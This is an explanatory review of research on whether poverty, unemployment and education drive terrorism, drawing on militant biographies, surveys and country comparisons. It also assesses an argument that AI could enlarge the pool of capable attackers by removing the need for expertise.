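In a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, the journalist Peter Bergen described his 2006 study with Swati Pandey of 79 jihadists responsible for five attacks: the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in Africa, the attacks of 11 September 2001, the 2002 Bali nightclub bombings and the 2005 London bombings. Every mastermind had a university degree, and more than half of all the attackers had attended university. Of those, more than half had scientific or technical degrees, most often in engineering.

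Bergen and Pandey chose attacks that had succeeded on a large scale. Such attacks need people who can cross borders, handle money and stick to a plan for months, so the 79 people they studied were probably more capable than the average person who wanted to attack the West. The planners had more education than the attackers as a whole, which is consistent with this selection effect.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog examined a larger and more varied set of 335 terrorists, including right-wing and left-wing extremists as well as jihadists, for their book *Engineers of Jihad*. Engineering was by far the most common subject among those who had attended university. Many peaceful graduates study engineering too, so the ranking alone doesn't prove that engineers are unusually prone to violence. To find out whether engineers are overrepresented, researchers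 have to compare their share of militant graduates with their share of other graduates from the same countries and generation. Even if engineers are overrepresented, this could be because they are drawn to extremism or because extremist groups seek out people who can build things.

### Recruits to the Islamic State

The largest set of records comes from entry forms that foreigners filled in when they reached Islamic State territory between early 2013 and late 2014. A defector is believed to have leaked the forms. The World Bank's *MENA Economic Monitor* (2016) analysed forms from 3,803 recruits. Their average age was 27, and 69 percent reported at least a secondary education. Fewer than 2 percent were illiterate.

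Recruits from the Middle East, North Africa, and South and East Asia had considerably more schooling than other people aged 20 to 35 in their home countries, while recruits from Europe had about as much as their compatriots. The World Bank warns that recruits may have exaggerated their education. The forms also cover almost none of the Iraqis and Syrians who joined locally. Foreigners had to pay for travel and cross a border, which probably kept out some of the poorest volunteers.

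Schooling is also a poor guide to how well these people were doing. Dodwell, Milton and Rassler (2016), in *The Caliphate's Global Workforce*, used a larger copy of the same leak, with about 4,600 records, and found that the recruits were relatively well educated for their home countries but had mostly held low-skilled jobs. A graduate who drives a taxi may not be poor, but he has less than he was led to expect, which is the situation Gurr's theory of relative deprivation describes.

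### Evidence that poor prospects matter

Three years after the first World Bank report, Abdel Jelil, Bhatia and colleagues (2019) used the forms for a more precise test in *Unemployment and Violent Extremism*. They sorted the 2,987 recruits with usable data, from 59 countries, by education and examined whether more people joined when unemployment was high among those with the same schooling in the same country. For example, if graduates in a country had more trouble finding work than school leavers did, they checked whether graduates made up more of its recruits.

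In countries near Syria, one more percentage point of unemployment was associated with about 42 more recruits. The association weakened quickly with distance and disappeared beyond about 2,500 kilometres. Because the method compares people within a country, differences between nations in religion, politics or policing can't easily explain the result. This is some of the best biographical evidence that economic conditions affect who joins.

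The result could arise because unemployed people give up less by leaving, as the opportunity-cost model holds, or because they are angrier or feel useless. Abdel Jelil and colleagues lean towards grievance, partly because the Islamic State reportedly paid its fighters little. The difference matters for abundance because a generous payment to people without jobs would still leave them with nothing to do and might not remove the grievance.

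Recruits could also state on the forms what role they wanted, and about 30 percent did. Those who wanted to be ordinary fighters were relatively likely to have only a primary education, and those who wanted to be administrators were relatively likely to have been to university. Volunteers for suicide missions more often had a secondary education. The World Bank found that recruits who had been out of work or in the military before joining were the most likely to choose a suicide mission. Poor and less educated people may therefore be more common in the lower ranks than among the planners and bombers whom researchers mostly study.

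Several well-known European attackers also don't match the picture of the militant as an educated professional. Abdelhamid Abaaoud, who led the attacks in Paris in November 2015, had been to prison, and the brothers Ibrahim and Khalid El Bakraoui, who blew themselves up in Brussels the following March, both had convictions for violent crime. A prison record makes it hard to find good legal work, so men like these gave up little in wages by joining a violent group. But they had grown up in Belgium, a rich country with a generous welfare state. If hardship influenced their choices, it was hardship relative to other Belgians, which would have remained even if growth had raised everyone's income equally.

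The American study by Katarzyna Jasko, Gary LaFree and Arie Kruglanski, which linked ideological violence to failure at work and rejection, also concerns setbacks more than poverty. The researchers compared violent extremists with non-violent ones, whereas the studies of Hezbollah and the Palestinian groups compared militants with the general public. A person can fail at work without being poor, so the finding is as compatible with the significance quest as with economic need.

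### Why educated members don't show that education breeds violence

Educated people take part more in politics of every kind, including voting, joining parties and signing petitions. An underground political movement would therefore probably contain many of them even if education made people more peaceful. In *Who Becomes a Terrorist* (2011), the political scientist Alexander Lee proposes comparing violent activists with non-violent activists who share their aims.

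Lee compared violent and non-violent activists in the movement against British rule in Bengal. Those who turned to terrorism had more education and better jobs than the average Bengali, but less education and wealth than the activists who stayed non-violent. Among people who already cared about the cause, then, higher status went with peaceful methods, which fits the opportunity-cost model because the better-off activists had more to lose. A researcher who compared the terrorists only with the general population would conclude that status encourages violence.

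Groups also choose whom to accept. In Bueno De Mesquita's (2005) model in *The Quality of Terror*, people with little ability or education are the most likely to volunteer because they have the least to gain from ordinary work. The organization then accepts only the most capable volunteers. As a result, its members are neither poor nor uneducated, even though a lack of economic opportunity increases the number of volunteers.

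Suppose 20 percent of a country's people are university graduates, but only 100 of the 1,000 people who volunteer for a violent group are. Graduates are then less than half as likely as other people to volunteer. If the group has 50 places and gives them all to graduates, someone who studied only its members might conclude that a university education makes people more likely to volunteer.

The model applies only if groups have more volunteers than places, and Palestinian groups did. A Hamas leader complained to Hassan about the "hordes of young men" who wanted suicide missions, and said it was hard to select only a few. The groups generally refused people under 18, sole breadwinners and married people with families. Some traits of the typical bomber may therefore reflect the groups' rules. For example, Berrebi found that married people were much less likely to take part, which could mean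 that they didn't volunteer or that recruiters rejected them.

### Recruits in good and bad times

In the selection model, abundance can make attackers less capable, a benefit that a simple count of attacks would miss. Suppose better jobs cut the number of graduates among the 1,000 volunteers from 100 to 30. The group would still fill its 50 places and could launch as many attacks as before, but 20 of those places would go to people with less schooling.

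*Economic Conditions and the Quality of Suicide Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2012) uses Israeli Security Agency reports to study 157 Palestinians who carried out or attempted suicide attacks on Israeli targets between September 2000 and December 2006. Thirty-nine of them failed because Israeli forces stopped them, their explosives didn't go off or they changed their minds. Thirty-one of the 157, or 20 percent, had attended or were attending an institution of higher education, compared with 8 percent of Palestinians. The researchers also recorded economic conditions in each attacker's home district during the quarter before the attack.

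Unemployment in a district was unrelated to the number of suicide attacks from it, but did predict the attackers' characteristics. When the unemployment rate was one percentage point higher, the next attacker was 1.37 percentage points more likely to have some higher education, 0.62 points more likely to be over 20 and 0.81 points more likely to have a record of militant activity. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that a ten-point fall in unemployment would reduce the share of attackers with higher education from about 20 percent to about 6 percent. Attackers from districts with high unemployment were also more likely to strike large cities.

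This supports the claim that prosperity makes terrorism less dangerous, and it concerns the attackers' ability as well as their motives. But the researchers found no consistent relation between unemployment and either the number of casualties or the chance of failure. They expect an indirect relation, because earlier work by two of them found that more qualified attackers killed more people when sent to important targets. They also lacked the data to compare each district only with itself over time, so lasting differences between districts could account for some of the pattern.

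Benmelech and colleagues counted everyone without a job as unemployed, including people who were not looking for one, and the rate averaged 59 percent. By that measure, a society that lived comfortably on payments from automated industry would have very high unemployment. The study can't separate the effect of having no job from that of having no money, because the two usually came together in the West Bank and Gaza. The researchers also found that greater income inequality in a district was associated with older and more experienced attackers and, less certainly, with more casualties. A boom that enriched only some people might therefore reduce the threat less, or not at all.

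Better opportunities could increase terrorism for a time. In *Rebel Tactics*, Bueno de Mesquita (2013) modelled rebel leaders who can choose conventional warfare, which needs many recruits, use irregular tactics such as terrorism, which need fewer, or give up. As peaceful life improves, recruits become scarce, and leaders who can no longer field an army may turn to terrorism. If life improves further, they may stop fighting altogether. In this model, a society could have fewer wars but more terrorist attacks on the way to abundance, before both declined.

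### Amodei's argument about ability and motive

Amodei's contrast between the disciplined biologist and the disturbed loner reflects the idea that ability and motive may be negatively correlated, meaning that people with more of one tend to have less of the other. He accepts that there are exceptions, including Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs to people he associated with modern technology and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years; Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher; and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. He thinks that such cases become famous because they are rare, and that skilled attackers are also harder to catch.

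Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose a country has 100,000 experts who could carry out a certain kind of mass attack and 100 million other adults who could not, and that one expert in a million would be willing to do it, compared with one in 100,000 of the others. The expected number of willing experts is 0.1, or roughly a one in ten chance that there is even one. Among the other adults, 1,000 are willing, but none has the skill. If AI removes the need for skill, the expected number of people both willing and able rises from 0.1 to just over 1,000.

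The negative correlation explains surprisingly little of this rise. In the next table, only the experts' willingness changes.

| Willingness of experts compared with others | Willing and able while skill is needed | Willing and able once it is not | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.1 | 1,000.1 | About 10,000-fold |
| The same | 1 | 1,001 | About 1,000-fold |
| Ten times | 10 | 1,010 | About 100-fold |

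Even if experts were ten times as willing as other people, removing the need for skill would multiply the number of potential attackers by a hundred, mostly because non-experts far outnumber experts. Amodei's warning therefore doesn't depend on his guess about the correlation. The correlation does affect how safe the world is now, and so how much worse AI could make it.

On the same figures, if abundance removed the motive of nine in ten willing people in every group, the country would still have about 100 people who were both willing and able. That is a thousand times as many as before AI, when almost no one had the skill. To cancel the effect of AI completely, abundance would have to remove the motive of all but one in 10,000 willing people. These numbers depend on their assumptions, most importantly that AI removes the need for skill entirely. If safeguards on AI models, control of materials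 or the difficulty of laboratory work kept most people from gaining the ability, the increase would be much smaller.

### The argument and the records

The biographies seem at first to contradict Amodei's claim that ability and motive are negatively correlated. Berrebi's figures imply that a Palestinian with some higher education was about ten times as likely to be among the militants as one without. In Benmelech and colleagues' data, the ratio is nearly three. If the claim were true, it seems both ratios should be below one.

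Selection by the groups could reconcile them. A person's chance of becoming a member is their chance of volunteering multiplied by the chance that the group accepts them. If the groups in Berrebi's data accepted educated volunteers at 20 times the rate of others, then educated people volunteered only about half as often as others, which is what Amodei would expect. If the groups accepted them at five times the rate, educated people volunteered twice as often. The datasets contain no rejected volunteers, so nobody can calculate the real preference from them. But for educated people to have volunteered less often than others, the preference would have to be very strong in Berrebi's sample and only moderately strong in the other.

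Amodei also means a much higher level of ability than these researchers measured. Finishing secondary school or starting a degree doesn't enable anyone to make a biological weapon. Only one of the 78 Hezbollah fighters whose schooling was known, or about 1 percent, had gone beyond a first university course, the same share as in the Lebanese population. None of these datasets could show whether specialists in virology are more or less violent than other people, because there are too few specialists and too few terrorists. In the worked example, the correlation between skill and motive across the whole population is only about -0.0001.

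The records weaken the reason Amodei gives for the correlation. He expects people with careers and good prospects to have too much to lose, yet the Jewish Underground included engineers and a pilot, and many Palestinian bombers left paying jobs. These people believed they were serving a cause that others around them admired. His reasoning fits lone attackers with private grievances better than it fits committed members of a movement. Amodei concedes part of this when he notes that ideological terrorists, such as the 11 September hijackers, often put in a great deal of time and effort.

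Lone attackers without special skills can already kill dozens of people. Bergen notes in his article for the Combating Terrorism Center that Omar Mateen, whom no terrorist group had trained, shot 49 people dead in an Orlando nightclub in 2016. Ivins, a leading US biological weapons researcher, killed five with his anthrax letters. Attackers with guns have not needed expertise to kill on that scale. The need for expertise protects people mainly against attacks that could kill thousands or millions, where Amodei expects AI to make the most difference.

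AI could also undo the benefit that Benmelech and colleagues found in a better economy. Their result suggests that when educated people have good jobs, violent groups have to rely on less capable recruits. If those recruits could get expert guidance from an AI system, the groups would have less need for educated members such as engineers. Prosperity would then protect people only to the extent that it reduced the number of volunteers.

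## Surveys: who approves of political violence

Violent groups choose their members, so biographical records leave out the people they rejected, but surveys can question a random sample of the whole population. If hardship makes people more willing to see others killed, poor people should approve of violence more often than richer people in the same country. In most surveys the difference is small, and in some the poor approve less. Unemployment is more strongly linked with violence than income is, mainly among educated people and among those who go on to commit violence.

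### Palestinian opinion in 2001

Krueger and Malečková used a poll by the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research, a think tank in Ramallah. The center interviewed 1,357 adults in the West Bank and Gaza face to face in December 2001, during one of the worst periods of the conflict with Israel.

| Occupation | Support armed attacks on Israeli targets | Say attacks on civilians achieved what negotiations could not | Say terrorism can be justified |
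|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 90% | 67% | 41% |
| Merchants, farmers and professionals | 87% | 64% | 43% |
| Housewives | 82% | 58% | 36% |
| Labourers, craftsmen and employees | 81% | 66% | 35% |
| Unemployed | 74% | 64% | 38% |

Unemployed Palestinians were the least likely to support armed attacks, with support 13 points lower than among merchants, farmers and professionals. But the poll included only 138 unemployed people and 120 in the other group, so the true gap could plausibly be between 3 and 22 points. The two groups gave almost the same answers about attacks on civilians. The poll is good evidence that the unemployed were no more supportive of violence than others, but weaker evidence that they were less supportive.

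Support also tended to rise with schooling. Supporters of armed attacks outnumbered opponents by 46 percentage points among people who could not read, 63 points among those with an elementary education, and 68 points among those who had gone beyond secondary school. In an earlier poll, from November 1994, 60 percent of people with nine years of schooling or less favoured a dialogue between Hamas and Israel, compared with 40 percent of those with a master's degree or doctorate.

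The respondents were living through a conflict, and about nine in ten of them supported attacks on Israeli soldiers. Approval that widespread is a poor guide to who would take part. Krueger and Malečková also warn that the results are highly specific to that conflict.

The same think tank had asked Palestinians about their finances before the second intifada, the uprising that began in September 2000. The share who thought their economic situation had improved over three years rose from 37.5 percent in mid-1998 to 43.3 percent in February 2000, while unemployment fell from 26 to 19 percent. The uprising therefore began after people had grown more satisfied with their finances, though their expectations could have changed in the last few months before it.

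### Indirect questions in Pakistan

Asking people directly about militants can endanger both respondents and interviewers, and many respondents refuse to answer or give whatever answer seems safe. Blair, Fair and colleagues (2013), in *Poverty and Support for Militant Politics*, avoided this problem by asking indirectly in a survey of 6,000 people in Pakistan's four main provinces. They asked how strongly people supported four real policies: polio vaccination, reform of the legal code for the tribal areas, a redefinition of the Afghan border, and teaching mathematics and science in religious schools. A randomly chosen half were also told that a militant group supported each policy. The groups were al-Qaeda, the Afghan Taliban, militants fighting over Kashmir, and sectarian militants.

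People tend to like a proposal more when they like whoever backs it. Because respondents were randomly chosen to hear about the militants' endorsement, a difference between the two halves' average answers measures how people feel about the group. If support for vaccination averages 80 out of 100 without the endorsement and 77 with it, people on average dislike the group. But a person who gives the policy 60 might dislike the Taliban or might simply distrust vaccines, and nobody can tell which from that one answer. Researchers can therefore compare the average feelings of rich and poor but can't identify individual supporters, which protects respondents.

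The method made people more willing to answer. At most 7.6 percent declined any of the endorsed questions, while 22 percent declined a direct question about al-Qaeda in the same survey. In other polls, about 40 percent had given no opinion on such groups.

Poor Pakistanis disliked the militants more than middle-income Pakistanis did. An endorsement from militants lowered support for a policy by about 2 points out of 100 among the poorest fifth and made almost no difference among middle-income people. Blair and colleagues describe the poor as up to 23 times more negative than the middle class, but the ratio is that large only because the middle-class figure is close to zero. The 2-point gap is small, about an eighth of the standard deviation (the typical spread) of people's answers.

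The gap came mostly from cities. An endorsement lowered support by about 4 points among the urban poor and 1 point among the rural poor. The drop was nearly 5 points among poor people in the urban parts of districts where militants had killed or injured people in the previous year. Blair and colleagues think this is because attacks often hit the street markets where poor people work and shop. If they are right, the poor dislike militants because of their exposure to violence, and a higher income would not by itself change anyone's opinion. Fair, Littman and colleagues (2016) point out in *Relative Poverty, Perceived Violence, and Support for Militant Politics* that such results could also reflect how poor or threatened people *feel*, which may differ from their actual circumstances.

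Other surveys do connect poverty with support for violence. *How do education and unemployment affect support for violent extremism?* (Bhatia and Ghanem, 2017) describes a study of 27 developing countries by Kiendrebeogo and Ianchovichina, which found that people with radical views were more likely to be unemployed, less educated and struggling to make ends meet. It also describes two studies that reached different conclusions from the same 2002 poll of 14 countries. Mousseau found the most support for Islamist terrorism among the urban poor, while Fair and Shepherd found that the very poor were less likely than others to support terrorist attacks. Blair and colleagues note that 39 percent of people in Mousseau's analysis had not answered the question about terrorism. These missing answers may explain some of the disagreement.

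### Educated people without suitable work

Bhatia and Ghanem suspected that researchers were missing an effect by studying education and employment separately. They used Gallup polls from 2011 and 2012 in Algeria, Egypt, Iraq, Lebanon, the Palestinian territories, Qatar, Tunisia and Yemen. In these polls, 7,134 people rated how morally justified the attacks of 11 September 2001 were, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Sixty percent chose 1 and 9.5 percent chose 5.

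Higher education lowered the average score by 0.15 points among people who had enough work or were not looking for any, but raised it by 0.10 points among people who were unemployed or had too little work. Unemployed people who had finished secondary school were the most likely to consider the attacks justified, while unemployed people with only primary schooling were less likely than workers with the same schooling. Income had no clear effect. The pattern fits Gurr's theory of relative deprivation and events before the first Palestinian uprising, which began in December 1987. According to figures that Krueger and Malečková cite from the economist Joshua Angrist, the real daily wages of Palestinian college graduates fell by around 30 percent between 1985 and 1988, while those of less educated workers held steady or rose slightly.

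The effects are small on a five-point scale, and both researchers are cautious about claiming causation. People with extreme views may, for example, find it harder to get or keep a job. But the pattern also appeared when they used a question about attacks on civilians, and in a separate international survey.

If the effect is causal, abundance would help only if it brought educated people work they considered worthy of them. The result concerns people who wanted more work than they had, so we can't infer from it how people would feel in a society where most had stopped looking for jobs. Suitable work for everyone would still leave most of the approval in place, because only 15 percent of those who considered the attacks completely justified were unemployed or underemployed.

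### Income and other risk factors

*Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) combines 127 studies from 20 mostly rich democracies to compare economic hardship with other influences. It separates radical attitudes, meaning approval of political violence, from stated willingness to use it and from violent behaviour. The table gives the average correlations for some of the factors it examines. A dash means there was no combined estimate, and an asterisk marks a result that could easily be due to chance.

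| Factor | Radical attitudes | Willingness to use violence | Violent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | -0.04 | -0.03* | – |
| More education | -0.07 | -0.03* | -0.04* |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.06* | 0.19 |
| Recent job loss | – | – | 0.37 |
| Feeling personally deprived compared with others | 0.11 | 0.14* | – |
| Feeling that one's group is deprived | 0.16 | 0.36 | – |
| Wanting significance | 0.14 | 0.11 | – |
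| Friends who break the law or hold radical views | 0.17 | – | 0.30 |
| Thrill-seeking | 0.31 | – | 0.19 |
| Making excuses for wrongdoing | 0.32 | 0.36 | – |
| Believing one's group is superior | 0.34 | 0.37 | – |
| Criminal record | 0.29 | – | 0.35 |
| Radical attitudes | – | 0.48 | 0.30 |

A correlation of zero means that two things are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 or -1 means that one predicts the other perfectly. If half the people in a survey are poor and half of all respondents approve of political violence, a correlation of 0.04 between poverty and approval means that 52 percent of poor respondents approve, compared with 48 percent of the rest. If poverty caused that whole difference and then disappeared, overall approval would fall from 50 to 48 percent. Thrill-seeking has a correlation of 0.31 with approval. If half the respondents were thrill-seekers, about two thirds of them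 would approve, compared with about one third of the rest.

In these countries, income is one of the weakest predictors of radical opinion. How deprived people feel predicts it better, especially when they feel that their group is deprived. But the income figure is an average of conflicting results. Richer people were less radical in American samples (-0.13) and more radical in a small set of samples from outside the United States and Europe (0.14).

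Unemployment predicts behaviour more strongly than it predicts attitudes, and recent job loss is a stronger predictor of behaviour still. These figures are the strongest support in the review for the view that economic security prevents violence, but both are uncertain. The estimate for job loss combines only two results. The estimate for unemployment could plausibly be as low as 0.06 or as high as 0.31, and it is larger in Europe than elsewhere. "Behaviour" includes minor political violence that people reported in questionnaires as well as terrorism. Unemployment may also be partly a sign of other problems, because low self-control and a criminal record are both associated with violent behaviour and either can lead to job loss.

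The strongest predictor of violent behaviour was previous time in prison (0.63), again from only two results. This suggests that abundance could help indirectly. If cheap goods reduced theft, fewer people would go to prison, and fewer might meet the people or develop the grievances that lead some prisoners into extremism. We can't tell from this correlation whether prison has that effect or whether violent people are more likely to be imprisoned.

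### Willingness to use violence in 40 countries

Many of these factors overlap, since an angry person may also feel deprived and have angry friends. In *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the 12 strongest predictors of willingness together, to see which still mattered after allowing for the others. They surveyed 10,407 people online in 2023. The participants were supporters of the main governing party in most countries, Muslims in Muslim-majority countries, and Hindus in India. They said, among other things, how willing they were to attack people who ridiculed or opposed their party or religion.

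Three of the 12 factors stood out. People were more willing to use violence if they could find moral excuses for it, were so committed to the cause that it controlled their lives, or felt mistreated for supporting it. A typical item on mistreatment was whether others had talked down to them, which is a matter of respect more than money. Believing that one's group is deprived was another of the 12, but it added much less once the other factors were taken into account.

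Bélanger and colleagues also questioned 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons. Moral excuses and obsessive commitment were again linked to willingness to use violence, but the link with mistreatment was weaker and might be due to chance. The researchers did not measure income. Because they chose supporters of governing parties, they probably also missed many people who feel that their side has lost. Excusing violence is also so close to being willing to use it that the excuses may simply express that willingness.

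### From approval to attack

Many people approve of political violence but few carry it out. Wolfowicz and colleagues report that fewer than 1 percent of people with radical views ever act on them. Suppose a million people approve of political violence and 100 of them will eventually attack somebody. If growing prosperity leads 200,000 of them to change their minds, approval falls by a fifth. The number of attackers also falls by a fifth, but only if those 200,000 were as likely to attack as the rest. If they were all lukewarm supporters who would never have attacked anyone, the number of attackers stays at 100.

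The opposite mistake is also possible, because no poll would detect something that stopped all 100 attackers but left the other 999,900 people's opinions unchanged. Unemployment might be an example, since it has little connection with opinion and a larger one with behaviour. So the weak link between income and approval doesn't rule out a stronger link between income and attacks.

Public opinion can still affect organized violence, because groups depend on sympathizers for money, shelter and silence. A fall in approval could weaken a group even if its most committed members never changed their minds. Someone working alone needs much less of this support.

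Surveys can reveal almost nothing about Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. If one person in a million belongs to it, a random sample as large as Bélanger and colleagues' would have about a 1 percent chance of including a member. Respondents who tick the wrong box by accident will outnumber any real members. Questions about political violence would also miss some members, since a person who wants to destroy everything may have no political cause to support.

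## Country comparisons: national income, terrorism, war and weapons programmes

Surveys rarely reach the few people who go on to kill, but national records of terrorism include their attacks. If prosperity weakens the motive for terrorism, richer countries should have less of it than poorer ones that resemble them in other ways. The raw figures seem to fit this, though they don't adjust for other differences between countries. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), terrorists killed 5,582 people worldwide in 2025, and just under 70 percent of the victims died in Pakistan, Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Western countries, which have about a tenth of the world's people, had 57 deaths, or 1 percent of the total.

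Those five countries are poor, but armed groups are also fighting their governments. Only 1 percent of the deaths in 2025 occurred outside countries affected by conflict. Researchers therefore have to separate the effect of income from the effects of war, weak government and geography. When they do, the relation between income and terrorism becomes weak or irregular, while the relation between income and war remains fairly strong.

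### Income and political freedom

*Poverty, Political Freedom, and the Roots of Terrorism* (Abadie, 2004), the best-known study of this kind, compares national income with terrorism risk ratings that a research firm produced for international investors. The ratings cover the risk in 186 countries, and to their interests abroad, for 2003 and 2004. The study then accounts for political rights, the number and size of language groups, and geography, since mountains, jungle and a large land area can help armed groups hide.

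A country ten times as rich as another had a risk score about 32 percent lower when Abadie held only world region constant. After he added the other factors, which he could do for 136 countries, the difference shrank to about 9 percent, with a margin of error from 27 percent lower to 14 percent higher. He therefore found no clear link between income and terrorism, though his figures don't rule out that wealth moderately reduces the risk.

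Terrorism also damages economies, so comparing rich and poor countries overstates how much poverty contributes to it. Abadie tried to remove this distortion by using only the differences in income that come from a country's distance from the sea. In his fullest version of this test, richer countries had slightly more terrorism, but the estimate is compatible with a tenfold rise in income causing anything from a one-third cut in risk to a near quadrupling, so it provides almost no evidence on whether abundance would reduce terrorism.

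Political freedom had a clearer effect. On Abadie's scale of political rights, from 1 (most) to 7 (fewest), the risk of terrorism was highest at about 5. It was 1.4 to 2.1 times as high there as in the freest countries, depending on the method. The most repressive countries had somewhat less terrorism than those in the middle, and North Korea had the lowest risk score of all. Countries are often partly free because they are changing from one political system to another, and their governments may be too weak to keep order. In Spain, for example, deaths from terrorism rose sharply when democracy began in the late 1970s and then gradually fell.

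Abundance could reduce terrorism more than Abadie's 9 percent suggests. Growth may make a country freer, and that estimate holds freedom constant, so it leaves out any reduction in terrorism that comes from greater freedom. Whether growth had this effect would depend on who controlled the wealth. A government funded by oil revenue has less need to bargain with its taxpayers, and one that owned highly productive machines might be in the same position.

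### The income at which terrorism peaks

Abadie tested whether terrorism rises or falls steadily with income, an approach that can miss a curved relationship. Enders and Hoover (2012), in *The Nonlinear Relationship between Terrorism and Poverty*, allowed for a curve and found that poverty strongly influences domestic terrorism, in which attackers and victims come from the country where the attack takes place.

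Enders and Hoover then studied a longer period with the economist Todd Sandler. *The Changing Nonlinear Relationship between Income and Terrorism* (2014) covers attacks that killed or injured someone between 1970 and 2010, in as many as 166 countries. Their main source, the Global Terrorism Database, has no data for 1993, so they compared the years before 1993 with the years after. They also used ITERATE, a database of transnational attacks, which involve more than one country. Their model lets the effect of income change gradually between poor countries and rich ones.

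| | 1970–1992 | 1994–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic attacks that took place in the poorer half of countries | 34% | 72% |
| Transnational attacks that took place in the poorer half | 24% | 61% |
| Income per person where transnational attacks were most common (Global Terrorism Database) | $4,316 | $800–$1,000 |
| The same, from ITERATE | $5,633 | About $480 |

In the later period, the poorest fifth of countries had 7 percent of domestic attacks. The next 30 percent of countries, with incomes from about Ghana's to somewhat above Paraguay's, had 65 percent, and the richest 40 percent had 10 percent. On average, a country in the Ghana-to-Paraguay band had nearly nine times as many attacks as one in the richest group.

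Enders and colleagues explain the curve partly by what militants and governments can afford. In most very poor countries, people can't afford to sustain a terrorist campaign. As incomes rise, militants and their supporters have more to spend. At still higher incomes, people have more to lose, and governments can afford to break up armed groups and protect likely targets. If this is right, growth could increase terrorism in the poorest countries before reducing it, while middle-income countries would mostly benefit.

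But in the ITERATE figures, the income level at which terrorism peaked fell by more than 90 percent between the two periods, and neither greed nor need changed that much. Enders and colleagues say this happened because left-wing groups, which had often attacked in rich countries, declined around the end of the Cold War, while religious and separatist groups in poorer countries became more active. That level therefore seems to depend heavily on which causes are attracting militants at the time. A new ideology that appealed to people in rich countries could move the peak again.

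Income was still linked to terrorism when Enders and colleagues allowed for political freedom, the rule of law, ethnic tension, inequality or unemployment. But they added these factors one at a time, which is a less demanding test than Abadie's, which included several at once. They also found that inequality was linked to more terrorism only before 1993, when many militants had economic aims. *Development, discrimination, and domestic terrorism*, which also found a curved relationship between income and terrorism, reports that rich countries generally have less domestic terrorism but remain vulnerable if they discriminate against minorities.

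### Where attacks happen and where attackers come from

Attackers' nationality is a better guide than the location of attacks to whether prosperity makes people less willing to attack. Location reflects where the targets are and how well the authorities protect them. Fifteen of the nineteen hijackers of 11 September 2001 were Saudi citizens, for example, so the attacks are counted mainly under Saudi Arabia in a database sorted by nationality, but under the United States in one sorted by location.

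Results can depend on whether attacks are counted by where they happen or by the attackers' home country. Between 1970 and 1992, countries from the 55th to the 70th percentile of income were the site of 25 percent of the transnational attacks in ITERATE but the home of the attackers in 44 percent. The richest tenth of countries were the site of 30 percent. Enders and colleagues conclude that low income describes the attackers' home countries better than the places they attack. This supports the case for abundance, since it suggests that some violence in rich countries begins in poorer ones.

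Foreign recruitment to the Islamic State is evidence against the idea that higher national income reduces terrorism. By the end of 2015, about 30,000 foreigners from at least 85 countries had joined. Benmelech and Klor (2020), in *What Explains the Flow of Foreign Fighters to ISIS?*, compared the number from each country with its economic, political and social conditions. More fighters came from countries with higher incomes and better health and education scores, and many came from countries with low inequality and well-developed political institutions. The number also depended on the size of a country's Muslim population. Benmelech and Klor suspect that ideology and the difficulty of fitting into culturally uniform Western societies mattered more than economic hardship.

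Their result seems to conflict with the link that Abdel Jelil and colleagues found between unemployment and recruitment, but both could be true. A Belgian may find it easier than a Bangladeshi to pay for a flight and cross a border, a difference that shows up when comparing countries. Among Belgians, those without jobs may still be more likely to go, which shows up when comparing people with different levels of schooling within a country.

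National averages can't show which people within a country become terrorists. Imagine two countries of a million people each. In one, four fifths of the people are poor and ten people become terrorists, while in the other, one fifth are poor and four become terrorists. All ten terrorists in the poorer country could be lawyers and engineers from its comfortable minority, angry at a corrupt government, so the comparison doesn't show that poor people are more dangerous. In that case, making the poor richer would change little unless it also changed the government. The biographies of militants that Krueger and Malečková studied suggest that this can happen in practice.

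### Education where conditions are good and bad

Education should reduce terrorism if it leads to good jobs and a say in politics. In *Great Expectations and Hard Times*, Brockhoff, Krieger and Meierrieks (2012) argue that in countries where it leads to neither, it may make people more aware of what they are missing. They tested this on domestic attacks in 133 countries from 1984 to 2007, comparing each year's attacks with schooling the year before. They statistically sorted the countries into two groups by income, growth, corruption, human rights, population growth and similar conditions.

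The group with worse conditions included all of sub-Saharan Africa and most of Latin America, Asia and the Middle East. In that group, countries with higher literacy and more children in primary school had more terrorism, while university enrolment made no difference. The group with better conditions included the rich democracies and some oil states and emerging economies. In that group, countries with more university students had less terrorism.

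A young population could explain the result for primary schooling. Brockhoff and colleagues measured primary schooling as the number of pupils per head of population, which is high wherever there are many children, and they had no data on the share of young people. But a young population could hardly explain the result for literacy, which they measured among people aged 15 and over.

The finding agrees with the surveys in which educated people without enough work were the most sympathetic to terrorism. University education may protect rich countries from terrorism because a degree there usually leads to a career. If AI created abundance by taking over much of graduates' work, those countries would keep their courts, elections and high incomes but could lose one of the conditions that seem to make education protective.

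### Terrorism in rich countries

Deaths from terrorism in the West rose from 15 in 2024 to 57 in 2025, while deaths worldwide fell by 28 percent. Seven of the 19 countries where the Institute for Economics & Peace recorded a deterioration were Western. Terrorism killed 28 people in the United States, the most since 2019. Two attacks caused about half of the Western deaths. A man killed 14 people with a truck in New Orleans in January, and two jihadists shot 15 people dead at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney in December. The numbers are so small that one year's increase is weak evidence of a trend.

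Over the past five years, people acting alone carried out 93 percent of fatal terrorist attacks in the West, and they were three times as likely to succeed as groups. In 2025 investigators could not connect 40 percent of Western attacks with any group or ideology, though in some cases they may have lacked information. Rich countries have become good at breaking up organizations, which raises the share of attacks by lone attackers even if the number of such attacks stays the same. So wealth has not eliminated lone attackers, though it may not be creating them.

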